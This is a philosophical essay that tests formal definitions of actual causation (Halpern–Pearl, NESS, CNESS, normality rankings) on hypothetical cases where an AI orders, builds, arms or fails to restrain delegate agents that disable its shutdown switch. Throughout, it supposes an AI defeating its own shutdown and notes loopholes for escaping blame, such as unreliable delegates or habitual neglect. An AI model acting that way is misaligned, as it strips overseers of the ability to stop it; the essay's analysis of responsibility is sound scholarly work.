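The original version can still be saved by a better model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, adds to the prisoner's story a variable that records whether the loaded gun was fired. Here the corresponding variable is K, for the key turning in the lock:

K = E AND D1

F = K OR D2

The key did not turn, so K was actually 0. Clause (b) now lets us return K to 0 while D1 is at 1 and D2 is at 0. The shutdown then works even though the AI handed over the key, so E is no longer a cause. Halpern proves that whenever the original version calls something a cause and the updated version does not, we can add variables to the model until the original agrees with the updated one. The original version may need these extra variables, but conveniently, its causes are always single variables.

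He does not think this settles the matter, because the variables his proof constructs can be unnatural, with no clear meaning in the story, and an analyst cannot always add them. In one application to software errors, the program's specification fixed the variables in advance. An automated audit of AI delegates would face a similar constraint if it could use only the events the system logged.

### When the other agent acts because the delegate declined

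Now connect the two agents. The other agent watches delegate 1 and disables the switch only because delegate 1 has declined:

D2 = NOT D1

F = (E AND D1) OR D2

As before, E = 1, D1 = 0, D2 = 1 and F = 1, so the AI handed over the key and nobody used it. Yet under the updated version, E is now a cause. Setting D1 to 1 by itself brings D2 to 0, and then F is 0 without the key and 1 with it. Before, E failed the check in which the other agent was stopped while the delegate still declined. That check no longer applies, because a single change now moves both agents, and undoing it restores what actually happened, where F = 1. The original version gives the same answer.

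Under the modified version, E alone is not a cause, because D1 can be held fixed only at its actual value, 0. But if E and D1 are both changed, the delegate reaches for the switch without a key and the other agent does not act, so F = 0. Changing either alone leaves F = 1, so the pair is a cause and E is part of it. The original and updated versions therefore contradict verdict 3, and so does the modified version if part of a cause counts as a cause.

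Neither version of the rule now works for the developer from the willing-delegate case. If the rule covers parts of causes, it counts the redundant order as a violation, as verdict 1 requires, but also the unused key, which contradicts verdict 3. If it covers only whole causes, it counts neither as a violation.

The two cases conflict because they have the same structure. In the unused-key case, the other agent acts exactly when delegate 1 declines, so the failure reduces to F = E OR (NOT D1), where E and NOT D1 are both true. The willing-delegate case reduces to F = I OR O, where I and O are both true. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the unused key and the redundant order alike, unless the models contain more detail.

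Halpern notices the same conflict between the rock-throwing story and another well-known example. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this puts in an antidote. The victim lives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and most people would not say that the antidote saved him. One remedy is to rank worlds by normality, so that a witness in which someone poisons the coffee does not count. Another is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison.

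For the key, that variable is again K, which represents whether anyone turned it. With K = E AND D1 and F = K OR D2, the key is not a cause under any of the three definitions, because K was 0 and we can hold it there. So verdict 3 holds once the model includes K.

The repair also makes Delegate 1's refusal (D1 = 0) a cause by itself under the modified version, where before it was only part of one. If we hold K at 0 and set D1 to 1, the other agent no longer acts, and the shutdown works. The refusal did bring in the other agent, but if the delegate had not refused, it would have disabled the switch itself with the AI's key. The witness therefore describes a delegate that uses a working key without disabling the switch. Few people would say that a delegate caused a failed shutdown by declining to sabotage it.

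### Choosing between two saboteurs

In the last case the AI decides which of two delegates to send, and either would disable the switch. S = 1 means that it sends delegate 1, and S = 0 that it sends delegate 2:

D1 = S

D2 = NOT S

F = D1 OR D2

The AI sends delegate 1 (S = 1). If it had sent delegate 2 instead (S = 0), the shutdown would also have failed. But delegate 2 stayed idle, so we may hold D2 at 0, and then setting S to 0 gives F = 0. S = 1 is therefore a cause under all three versions, with the same witness as in the backup case. That answer was welcome in the backup case but is strange here, because choosing one saboteur over an equally effective one seems to make no difference to whether the shutdown fails.

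The definitions cannot distinguish the cases because the equations do not record whose agent delegate 2 is. In the backup case, setting I to 0 means that the AI does nothing wrong and a stranger acts instead, whereas setting S to 0 here means that the AI commits the same wrong through delegate 2.

Halpern discusses a version of this by Hall, in which an engineer flips a railway switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The flip is not a cause of the arrival under any of the three definitions if the model has one variable for the track the train takes, but it is a cause under all three if the model has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right". A third model records whether each track is blocked.

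For the saboteurs, the single variable A is the number of the delegate that acts, and F is 1 whether A is 1 or 2. In the third model, L1 is 1 if someone has locked delegate 1 out of the switch, and L2 is 1 if someone has locked out delegate 2. Nobody has locked out either delegate, so L1 = L2 = 0. The equation for the failure is F = (S AND NOT L1) OR (NOT S AND NOT L2).

| Variables in the model | Original | Updated | Modified |
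|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2: whether each delegate acts | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| A: which delegate acts | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| L1 and L2: whether each delegate is locked out | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

In the bottom row, the original and updated versions use a witness in which someone has locked out delegate 2, so that sending delegate 1 becomes decisive. The modified version does not allow this witness, so the choice is no longer a cause, which Halpern counts as a success. The choice is still part of a cause, however, because changing S and L2 together makes the shutdown work, but changing either alone does not. For the top row, Halpern relies on normality, because a world where the switch points left and the train does not go left is less normal than the actual one.

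These results don't clear an AI that could have sent nobody, since sending delegate 1 is then a but-for cause in every model. The table matters when the AI controlled only which delegate to send. Suppose a manager tells it to hire one of two contractors, both of which happen to be compromised. Most people would hesitate to say that its choice between them caused the shutdown to fail, and only the model with A fully matches that judgment.

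### Whether the modeller may choose

Halpern defends this dependence on variables. He argues that if a model has variables for how an outcome came about, that suggests we care how it came about, and the answer should reflect this. His example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it. The willing-delegate case has the same equations, so his argument applies there too.

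Suppose we care whether the delegate acted on the order alone, on its own decision alone, or on both. Give each possibility a variable, and let D be 1 if any of the three is 1. In fact the delegate acted on both. Under the modified definition, we can now hold "order alone" and "own decision alone" at 0 and withdraw the order. "Both" becomes 0, the delegate does nothing, and the shutdown works. The order, previously only part of a cause, is therefore now a cause, even though without it the delegate would still have disabled the shutdown on its own decision alone.

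Suppose instead that the delegate had made up its mind and never opened the AI's message. We can represent this with a variable M for the order being what moves the delegate:

M = I AND NOT O

D = O OR M

In this case, the actual value of M was 0, and the instruction is neither a cause nor part of a cause under any of the three definitions. The delegate's own decision is a cause by itself.

All three models give the same D for every combination of I and O, and differ only in how they describe the causal path to D. Each answer fits its story, because an order contributed something if it combined with the delegate's own reasons and nothing if nobody read it.

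The objection is that the modeller can keep adding variables. Halpern himself constructs an endless series of models in which, under the updated definition, the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one, even though each addition leaves every relation among the existing variables unchanged.

The start of the series is easy to reproduce. Suppose the AI rotated its log files on the night a delegate disabled the switch, and the rotation had nothing to do with the failure. Now add a variable for an audit program that is always switched off. If the program had been running and the old logs had still been there, it would have found the sabotage and repaired the switch. Under the updated version, rotating the logs is now a cause of the failed shutdown, with the running audit program as the witness. Adding a further variable, built to cancel this one, makes the rotation a non-cause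 again.

Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it is a problem in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Judgments about causes should change with such discoveries, but the discoveries are rare, because we would probably have already noticed any factor that mattered in ordinary circumstances. He also proves that the flipping stops if we take normality into account. If it is abnormal for any added variable to depart from the value its equation gives it, then adding detail to the model can never turn a single event that is not a cause into one that is.

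He concedes that this assumption is strong. Witnesses often depart from the equations. The usual witness for Suzy's throw, for example, is a world where neither child throws, although the equations have both of them throwing. The protection also works in only one direction, because added detail can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as K did for the unused key. A developer that wants to clear its own AI can therefore keep refining the model, but a critic cannot use the same method to turn the AI from a non-cause into a cause.

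A partial remedy is to require each added variable to describe something a record could confirm. K passes this test because a lock can log whether a key turned. M passes if the delegate's message history shows that it never opened the order. The test does not help with the two saboteurs, because a log that shows delegate 1 acting and delegate 2 idle supports the model with D1 and D2 just as well as the model with A. Both models contain the same facts, but the AI's choice causes the shutdown to fail in only one of them.

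## Causes as necessary parts of sufficient sets

The Halpern–Pearl definitions are based on dependence in altered circumstances and differ in which alterations they allow. Lawyers have a rival test that starts from what actually happened. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and the set would not have guaranteed it without the act. Such an act is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, drawing on Hart and Honoré, to replace the but-for test.

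This account easily handles the merging fires and the two simultaneous saboteurs. Each fire, like each act of sabotage, is a sufficient set on its own, so each is a cause regardless of what the other would have done.

### Sufficiency in a set of equations

The philosopher Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translated Wright's test into causal models. He treats an equation as a bundle of causal laws. F = D1 OR D2, for example, combines "if D1 = 1, then F = 1" with "if D2 = 1, then F = 1". Two definitions follow:

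- A set of values is *sufficient* for F = 1 if the equation for F gives 1 whenever the variables in the set have those values, whatever values we give all the other variables by hand.
- X = x is a *direct NESS cause* of F = 1 if both actually happened and X = x belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for F = 1 but would not be sufficient without it.

The act only has to be a necessary part of one sufficient set, however many others there are. The but-for test is much stricter because it requires the act to be necessary for the outcome.

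### Direct causes and the delegate in between

Direct NESS gives a bad answer in the creation case, where D = C AND U and F = D, because it does not count the AI's creation of the delegate as a direct cause of F = 1. The AI created the delegate (C = 1) and the design was faulty (U = 1), but these two facts are not sufficient for F = 1, because if we set D to 0 by hand, the shutdown works. Any set sufficient for F = 1 must contain D = 1, which is sufficient alone, so the delegate's act is the only direct cause.

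The best-known account of responsibility based on NESS appears to avoid this. Braham and Van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, wanted to allocate responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, and they used game theory to do so. Each party chooses a strategy, and the strategies together fix the outcome in one step. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, points out that their causal condition is then direct NESS in a model with a single equation. In the creation case the delegate's strategy is "disable the switch if created", which is what U already records, so the game is:

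F = C AND U

Now C = 1 and U = 1 together are sufficient for F = 1, but U = 1 alone is not, so the AI is a cause.

The events are the same, and we have only removed the variable for the delegate's act. This is awkward for a definition meant to cover action through others, because under it the AI's act counts as a contribution only when the model leaves out the delegate's act. An investigator who learned from a log what the delegate did, and added it to the model, would clear the AI.

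Using strategies as variables also creates a problem in the backup case. The second agent's strategy is "disable the switch if delegate 1 fails to". If B = 1 means that it has adopted this strategy, the game is F = I OR B. B = 1 is then sufficient alone, so an agent that did nothing counts as a cause. Beckers makes this objection with a story about a poisoner and a hidden watcher who would have made the poisoner shoot the victim had he not used the poison. He adds that causes are normally events, omissions or their properties, and a conditional plan is none of these. He allows that games written out move by move might represent indirect causation. The slides of McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, also note that some causal information does not fit one-shot games.

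### Chains of direct causes

In Wright's fuller version, X = x is a *NESS cause* of F = 1 if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other. In the creation case, C = 1 is a direct cause of D = 1, because C = 1 and U = 1 together guarantee D = 1 and U = 1 alone does not. D = 1 is in turn a direct cause of F = 1. The AI is therefore a NESS cause when the model includes the delegate's act.

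But chains also pick up people who did the right thing. Suppose that in the backup case the AI refuses to instruct delegate 1, so I = 0. The equations are still D1 = I, D2 = NOT D1 and F = D1 OR D2, which now give D1 = 0, D2 = 1 and F = 1. Going through the steps:

1. I = 0 is sufficient for D1 = 0, so the refusal is a direct cause of delegate 1's inaction.
2. D1 = 0 is sufficient for D2 = 1, so that inaction is a direct cause of the backup's act.
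3. D2 = 1 is sufficient for F = 1, so the backup's act is a direct cause of the failed shutdown.

The refusal is therefore a NESS cause of the failure. If the AI gives the order instead, the order is also a NESS cause, through D1 = 1. So an AI under a rule against causing failed shutdowns would break the rule whatever it did. Beckers finds the same result in the rock-throwing story, where Suzy's *not* throwing becomes a cause of the bottle breaking, and he calls it unacceptable.

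### Comparing the routes

An obvious repair is to require that the alternative act would not also have led to the outcome. Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed such a definition. Under it, the AI's refusal to give the order does not count as a cause of the failure, because giving the order would also have led to it. Unfortunately, giving the order does not count as a cause either, because refusing would also have led to the failure.

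Beckers's later definition, Counterfactual NESS or CNESS, compares the routes. X = x is a *CNESS cause* of F = 1 if two conditions hold:

- X = x is a NESS cause of F = 1 along some path, meaning a particular series of variables between the two.
- X has another value, x′, such that if X were set to x′, it would not be a NESS cause of F = 1 along that path or any part of it.

Both choices in the backup case lead to F = 1, by different routes:

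| The AI's choice | Chain to the failed shutdown | Variables in between |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the order | I = 1, D1 = 1, F = 1 | D1 |
| Refuses | I = 0, D1 = 0, D2 = 1, F = 1 | D1 and D2 |

If the AI gave the order, its route to the failure runs through D1 only. Refusing would have produced the failure only through D1 and D2 together, which is neither the same route nor part of it, so the order is a CNESS cause. If the AI refused, its route runs through D1 and D2. Giving the order would have produced the failure through D1 alone, which is part of that route, so the refusal is not a CNESS cause. Both results agree with ordinary judgment.

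In the willing-delegate case (D = I OR O, F = D), the order is sufficient for D = 1, and D = 1 is sufficient for F = 1. If the AI had withheld the order, the delegate would have acted on its own decision, and withholding it would have contributed nothing to F = 1. The order is therefore a CNESS cause by itself, whereas it is only part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. A developer using CNESS does not have to extend the rule to parts of causes for it to cover the order.

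That matters most for the unused key, where F = (E AND D1) OR D2. E = 1 could be necessary only to a sufficient set that also contained D1 = 1, but delegate 1 declined to use the key (D1 = 0), so the key is not even a NESS cause. This holds whether the other agent acted independently or because delegate 1 declined, since the equation for F is the same in both cases. Beckers uses this pair of cases, told as the story of the loaded gun, to argue against the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which counts the key as part of a cause only in the second case.

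CNESS separates the redundant order from the unused key without any added variable because it uses the variables between act and outcome, which the Halpern–Pearl definitions only hold fixed. However, *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing failures in systems of many AI agents, proves that in a restricted class of "monotone" models, parts of causes under the modified definition are exactly the NESS causes. The disagreements in the cases here arise when one party's act influences another's.

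The modified definition and CNESS also disagree about the delegate. Suppose that the AI disables the switch itself and at the same moment orders an obedient delegate to do the same, and that either act would be enough. If I = 1 covers both of the AI's acts, then D = I and F = I OR D. Under the modified definition, the AI's conduct is a but-for cause, so the minimality condition excludes the delegate's act from every cause. Under CNESS, both are causes. Beckers takes the example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in whose version a gang leader and his men all shoot the same victim. Rosenberg and Glymour call it morally intolerable that only the leader should count as a cause. An order to sabotage would likewise be a poor excuse for an agent that carried it out, and verdict 1 allows both to be fully responsible.

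### Where CNESS goes wrong

CNESS does not solve the case where an AI chooses between two saboteurs, with D1 = S, D2 = NOT S and F = D1 OR D2. It counts the choice as a cause of the failure, although the shutdown would have failed either way. This is because sending delegate 1 leads to the failure through D1, sending delegate 2 would have led to it through D2, and neither route is part of the other.

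Philosophers call such a case a switch, and Beckers, in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, acknowledges that most of the literature denies that switches are causes. He also notes that authors disagree about whether these equations fit the stories people tell about switches. This disagreement matters because the verdict changes with the model. In the model from the previous section that records whether each delegate is locked out (L1 and L2), S acts on F with no variable in between, so both choices work along the same empty path and the choice is no longer a CNESS cause.

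The defence is less convincing when the same equations describe a refusal. Suppose the backup agent reads the AI's messages instead of watching delegate 1, so that D2 = NOT I. Apart from the variable names, the equations are now the same as in the two saboteurs example. If the AI gives the order, the shutdown fails through D1, and if it refuses, the shutdown fails through D2. Changing where the backup agent gets its information is therefore enough to make the refusal a CNESS cause of the failed shutdown, which is the result CNESS was supposed to remove.

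A lock on delegate 1 has a similar effect. Return to the backup that watches delegate 1, and let L1 = 1 mean that somebody has locked that delegate out of the switch:

D1 = I AND NOT L1

D2 = NOT D1

F = D1 OR D2

If the AI refuses and nobody has locked delegate 1 out, the refusal is not a CNESS cause, as before. If somebody has locked delegate 1 out, the refusal still leads to the failure through D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, but giving the order would have had no effect, since the lock alone guarantees D1 = 0. The order would therefore not have produced the failure along any route, so the refusal becomes a cause. This means an AI that declined to give the order would be blameless if the order would have worked, but a cause of the failure if it would not.

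Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reports a related flaw in another of his earlier definitions, which he considers very similar to CNESS. Under that definition, Suzy's failure to throw becomes a cause of the shattering once the model includes a variable for her accuracy. He offers a new definition that avoids this flaw.

Beckers bases the new definition on the idea that causal claims help people learn and communicate the structure of a causal model they are not fully certain about. We should therefore also consider simpler models, made by deleting arrows between variables. We may delete an arrow from one variable to another only if the actual values of the second variable's remaining inputs still guarantee its actual value. The deletion must also remove all influence of the first variable on the second, including any indirect influence. Where the deleted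 input used to matter, the second variable's equation becomes open, meaning that it allows more than one value. An act is a cause if, in some model simplified in this way, the outcome might not have happened without the act.

When the AI gives the order in the backup case, D1 = 1 guarantees F = 1, so we may delete the arrow from D2 to F. The equation becomes "F = 1 if D1 = 1, otherwise F is 0 or 1". In this simplified model the shutdown might have worked without the order, so the order is a cause. When the AI refuses, we cannot delete that arrow, because D1 = 0 does not guarantee F = 1. The failure does not depend on the refusal in any simplified model, with or without a lock on delegate 1.

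| The AI's conduct | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS | CNESS | Beckers's 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the saboteur | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Orders a willing delegate | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Gives the order, with a backup waiting | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Refuses; the backup watches delegate 1 | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
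| Refuses; delegate 1 is locked out anyway | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Refuses; the backup watches the AI | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Hands over an unused key; the other agent is independent | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Hands over an unused key; the other agent watches delegate 1 | Part of a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
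| Chooses between two saboteurs (D1 and D2 in the model) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

Every but-for cause is also a cause under all four definitions, so none of them separates the AI from the operators who launched it.

### Definitions that reject switches

All four definitions count both the AI's choice to send one saboteur instead of another and its refusal to give the order when the backup watches the AI as causes, although these choices only redirect the sabotage. Some definitions exclude such choices but have other problems. On Andreas and Günther's definition, an event that is certain to happen in a model has no causes, so the choice between saboteurs is not a cause. Beckers replied that this definition also makes Suzy's throw a cause of Billy's throw, although the two children act independently. In the backup case, it would likewise make the AI's order a cause of the second agent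 having been ready.

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, make switches their main objection to CNESS and to Beckers's 2025 definition. Their own proposal has three conditions:

- The outcome would change if the act were different and we set certain other variables by hand, to any values we like. We may set only variables that the change of act leaves as they were, and every change must be needed.
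- A path leads from the act to the outcome on which every variable in between also changes and is itself a cause.
- The alternative act would not meet the two conditions above.

With two saboteurs, changing the choice S changes both D1 and D2, so we may not set either by hand. The shutdown still fails when S changes, so the choice is not a cause of the failure. A refusal that redirects the sabotage to a backup is not a cause either.

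But the backup case, as written, has the same feature. Withholding the order changes both D1 and D2, which leaves nothing for us to set, so the AI's order is not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result. They argue that any definition that rejects switches must also reject a backup modelled so coarsely, and that the modeller should supply the missing detail. If we add the backup's readiness, B, so that D2 = B AND NOT D1, we may set B to 0, and the order becomes a cause again. This demand seems reasonable, since the stranger might not have been ready.

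They claim that theirs is the first definition in this framework to classify all the standard test cases correctly. But when the other agent acts only because delegate 1 declines, the definition counts the unused key as a cause, contrary to verdict 3, unless the model also has the variable K for the key turning in the lock. We may set D1 to 1, because handing over the key does not affect D1. The other agent then stays idle, and the shutdown fails with the key and works without it. Neither setting D1 to 1 nor removing the key is enough on its own to make the shutdown work, and no variable lies between E and F, so all three conditions hold.

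A developer choosing among these definitions therefore has to decide whether it is worse to count an AI as a cause when it merely chose between saboteurs or when nobody used its key. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), some authors have stopped looking for a single definition of actual causation and argue for several.

### Delegates whose choices the equations leave open

All the models so far assume that the equations settle what every delegate does. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different occasions. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops the assumption by letting an equation list several possible values. For a delegate that may or may not obey, and does nothing without an order:

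D is 0 or 1 if I = 1, and D = 0 if I = 0

F = D

Suppose the AI gives the order and the delegate obeys. Under NESS and CNESS, the AI cannot be a cause here, because neither the order nor anything else guarantees D = 1. D = 1 therefore has no sufficient set, and the causal chain from the AI ends at the delegate's choice. If responsibility required causation in this sense, an AI could escape it by employing slightly unreliable delegates.

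The usual remedy is to add a background variable that fixes how the delegate would respond, much as U does in the creation case. Beckers objects that this commits the model to facts that may not exist. In his example, a patient receives no treatment and does not recover. A deterministic model must settle whether the treatment would have cured her, but his models can leave both answers possible. For a delegate that never received an order, the corresponding question is whether it would have obeyed.

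To work out what would have happened otherwise in such a model, we hold fixed how the delegate responded to the actual circumstances and leave open how it would have responded to others. Here, we hold fixed that the delegate obeys when I = 1. Setting I to 0 gives D = 0 and F = 0, so the failure depends on the order. The AI is therefore a cause under Beckers's 2025 definition, even though the delegate could have disobeyed.

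In the harder case, the delegate may or may not sabotage the switch, whether or not it is ordered to, so D can be 0 or 1 whatever the value of I. The AI gives the order and the delegate sabotages the switch. If the order influences the delegate at all, the model has an arrow from I to D. Without the order, the delegate might have left the switch alone, which is enough to make the AI a cause under Beckers's definition. If the delegate ignores orders, the model has no arrow from I to D, so the delegate's act stays fixed when we withdraw the order, and the AI is not a cause.

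The verdict depends on whether the model has an arrow from the order to the delegate's action, and Beckers shows that a record of which outcomes are possible under each intervention cannot reveal this. Testers would see the delegate sometimes disable the switch and sometimes not, with or without the order. If sabotage became more common after an order, that would be good evidence of influence. But these models list possibilities without probabilities, and Beckers leaves a probabilistic version of his definition for later work. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) raises a different difficulty, that it is unclear how his models would represent actions unfolding over time. Modelling a delegate that wavers, asks the AI for confirmation and only then cuts the wire would require such a representation.

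## Failing to restrain the delegate, and what counts as normal

An AI that oversees a delegate can let a shutdown fail without doing anything at all. In the restraint case, the delegate tries to disable the switch (T = 1), and the AI could stop it but does not (R = 0):

D = T AND NOT R

F = D

With these values, D = 1 and F = 1. Setting R to 1 gives D = 0 and F = 0, so the AI's inaction is a but-for cause of the failed shutdown. Verdict 4 requires this result when the delegate is the AI's own.

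### Building a saboteur and not stopping one

To compare this with the creation case, let X = NOT R, so that X = 1 means the AI leaves the delegate free to act.

| Creation case | Restraint case |
|---|---|
| D = C AND U | D = X AND T |
| F = D | F = D |
| C = U = 1 | X = T = 1 |

The two models differ only in their variable names. Every intervention on one corresponds to an intervention on the other with the same effect on F. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat an AI that did not stop a saboteur the same as an AI that built one.

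Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism: two stories have the same structure, but people judge them differently. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers die if the weather is hot and the neighbour does not water them, so the example has the same structure as the restraint case, with the heat in place of the delegate. Some philosophers say that the heat killed the flowers and the neighbour did not.

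Calling building an act and not restraining a mere absence does not clearly separate the cases, because the line between acts and absences is hard to draw. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether a film hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or just not breathing. Delegates raise the same difficulty. Suppose the delegate needs a credential to reach the switch, and it holds the same credential at noon in each of two cases. If the credential expires every hour and the AI keeps renewing it, the AI acts. If it lasts until somebody revokes it and the AI leaves it alone, the AI omits to act.

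### Everyone who could have stepped in

For an AI with a duty to supervise, the match between the two models does little harm, since verdicts 1 and 4 make it a cause in both. The trouble starts when others could also have stopped the delegate. With n such parties:

D = T AND NOT R1 AND NOT R2 AND … AND NOT Rn

F = D

Nobody steps in, so every R is 0. Setting any one of them to 1 gives F = 0, so each party's inaction is a but-for cause. With the two simultaneous saboteurs, by contrast, neither act was a but-for cause.

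Let R1 belong to the supervising AI and R2 to an unrelated agent on the same network that has no duty to watch anybody. R1 and R2 play the same role in the equation, so the bystander is as much a cause as the supervisor, which contradicts verdict 4. If any member of a swarm as large as the one in the July 2026 incident could have stopped a saboteur, there would be about 1,200 such causes.

Halpern discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat a patient, Billy, and forgets. Any of the other 99 could have treated him. Halpern's simplest answer is to give the other doctors no variables, which makes their inaction part of the background. This works only because the modeller has already decided whose inaction matters. His other answer keeps all the variables and adds a new kind of information to the model.

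### Counting only normal worlds

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, combined causal models with a theory of what is normal, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea. They call an assignment of values to all the model's variables a world, and order worlds by how normal they are. They then add to the definition of a cause the requirement that the witness be a world at least as normal as the actual one. They build on the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, and Halpern says the approach applies to the modified one without change.

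The ordering need not rank every pair of worlds. As a rough guide, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none takes a less typical value. If some values are more typical and others are less typical, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically follow their equations, so the consequences of typical events are typical.

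"Typical" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen according to moral rules, laws, company policies or how a machine is supposed to work. For the supervising AI and the bystander, it means what each is supposed to do.

| World | T | R1 | R2 | F | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| The AI steps in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | More normal: the AI does its duty |
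| The bystander steps in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Less normal: nobody expects this of it |
| The delegate never tries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More normal: there is no attempted sabotage |

The AI's inaction is a cause because it has a witness that counts, the second row. The bystander's inaction is not a cause because its only witness, the third row, does not count. Verdict 4 now holds in full.

The third row is still odd, because the ranking makes a world in which an agent stops a saboteur unasked less normal than one in which the sabotage succeeds. Halpern ranks the hospital case the same way, with a doctor treating somebody else's patient being less normal than the patient going untreated. Hospitals have reasons to discourage such treatment, but it is less obvious that the operators of an AI system should want other agents not to intervene while a delegate disables the shutdown mechanism. An agent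 told to report what it sees would count as a supervisor under this ranking.

People who disagree about whether omissions are causes can use the same equations but rank worlds differently by normality. Philosophers such as Helen Beebee and Michael Moore, who deny that omissions cause anything, can rank inaction as always more normal than action. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer, who hold that omissions are causes in such cases, can rank the world where somebody steps in as high as the world where the delegate never tries, which makes the bystander a cause as well. Verdict 4 follows Sarah McGrath, who holds that whether an omission is a cause depends on whether the party was supposed to act.

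### More and less of a cause

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes. They predict that people will more readily call something a cause the more normal its most normal witness is. In applying this to Anne's spilled gasoline and Bob's cigarette, they draw on the law's scale of guilt and treat carelessness as less abnormal than negligence, and negligence as less abnormal than malice.

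The restraint case works the same way. Suppose the AI has a standing duty to keep its delegate locked out of the switch and neglects that duty. The best witness for the AI's neglect is a world in which only the delegate's conduct remains abnormal, and the best witness for the delegate's act is a world in which only the AI's neglect does. If the delegate carelessly deleted the shutdown program while clearing disk space, the first world is more normal, so the AI's neglect is the greater cause. If the delegate sabotaged the switch on purpose, the second world is more normal, so the delegate's act is the greater cause.

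Anne and Bob both remain causes whether or not Bob was malicious, so the result is milder than the legal rule, which excuses Anne if he was. Even this milder result is awkward for a supervisor, because its purpose may have been to prevent deliberate sabotage.

### Telling the redundant order from the unused key

The ranking also resolves the conflict between the willing delegate's redundant order and the unused key. These two cases have the same structure when the other agent acts only because delegate 1 declines.

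The witness for the order is a world in which the AI gives no order and the delegate has not decided on sabotage. Both changes are improvements, so the witness is more normal than what happened, and the order remains a cause under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified one. The witness for the key is a world in which the AI keeps the key and delegate 1 reaches for the switch without it. The AI behaves better in that world but the delegate behaves worse, so it is incomparable with the actual world. The witness therefore does not count, and the key is neither a cause nor part of one. Verdict 3 holds without the extra variable K for the key turning in the lock.

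This depends on the difference between "incomparable" and "equally normal". *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), an earlier paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, ranked worlds with numbers instead. For the story of the bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee, it considers giving rank 0 to a world with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to a world with one of them, and rank 2 to a world with both. What happened (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) then tie at 1. A tie is enough under the later requirement, so the antidote would count as a cause of the victim's survival. To avoid that result with numbers, unpoisoned coffee with antidote would have to be more normal than poisoned coffee without it. Halpern and Hitchcock find that unnatural and prefer to say that the two cannot be compared.

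### When nobody ever supervises

Suppose the AI works in an organisation where the written policy requires every AI to supervise its delegates, but none of them does. Then R = 0 is what usually happens, although R = 1 is what ought to happen. The witness, in which the AI restrains the delegate, is therefore less normal than what happened if "normal" means what usually happens, and more normal if it means what ought to happen.

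| Standard | The AI steps in, compared with what happened | Is the AI's inaction a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Less normal | No |
| What the policy requires | More normal | Yes |
| Both, neither taking priority | Incomparable | No |

The bottom row matters most because it follows naturally from taking both standards seriously. Halpern and Hitchcock cite the mixing of different kinds of normality as a reason to leave worlds unranked. An incomparable witness does not count, so the AI's neglect is not a cause unless someone decides that the policy outweighs the practice.

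Jonathan Livengood raised a similar problem with Halpern and Hitchcock, asking whether people can escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. In his example, the neighbour agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, so nobody expects her to do it. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that she is no less morally guilty, but that people will call her less of a cause because the homeowner chose her. By that reasoning, if an AI never supervises its delegates, some of its causal responsibility would pass to whoever put it in charge of them.

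The loophole is wider for AI systems than for neighbours. One developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and if they all neglect their delegates, the developer has made neglect typical. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether the relevant standard is what is typical for the individual or for its population, though the two may hardly differ for identical copies.

*Cause and Norm* (2009), by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, offers some evidence about which standard people use when the two conflict. It describes an experiment that Knobe ran with Ben Fraser. In the scenario, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left for an important message. Subjects rated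 whether each person caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Agreement averaged 5.2 for the professor, while subjects disagreed that the assistant caused it. Since both groups usually take pens, the rule against professors taking them must explain the difference.

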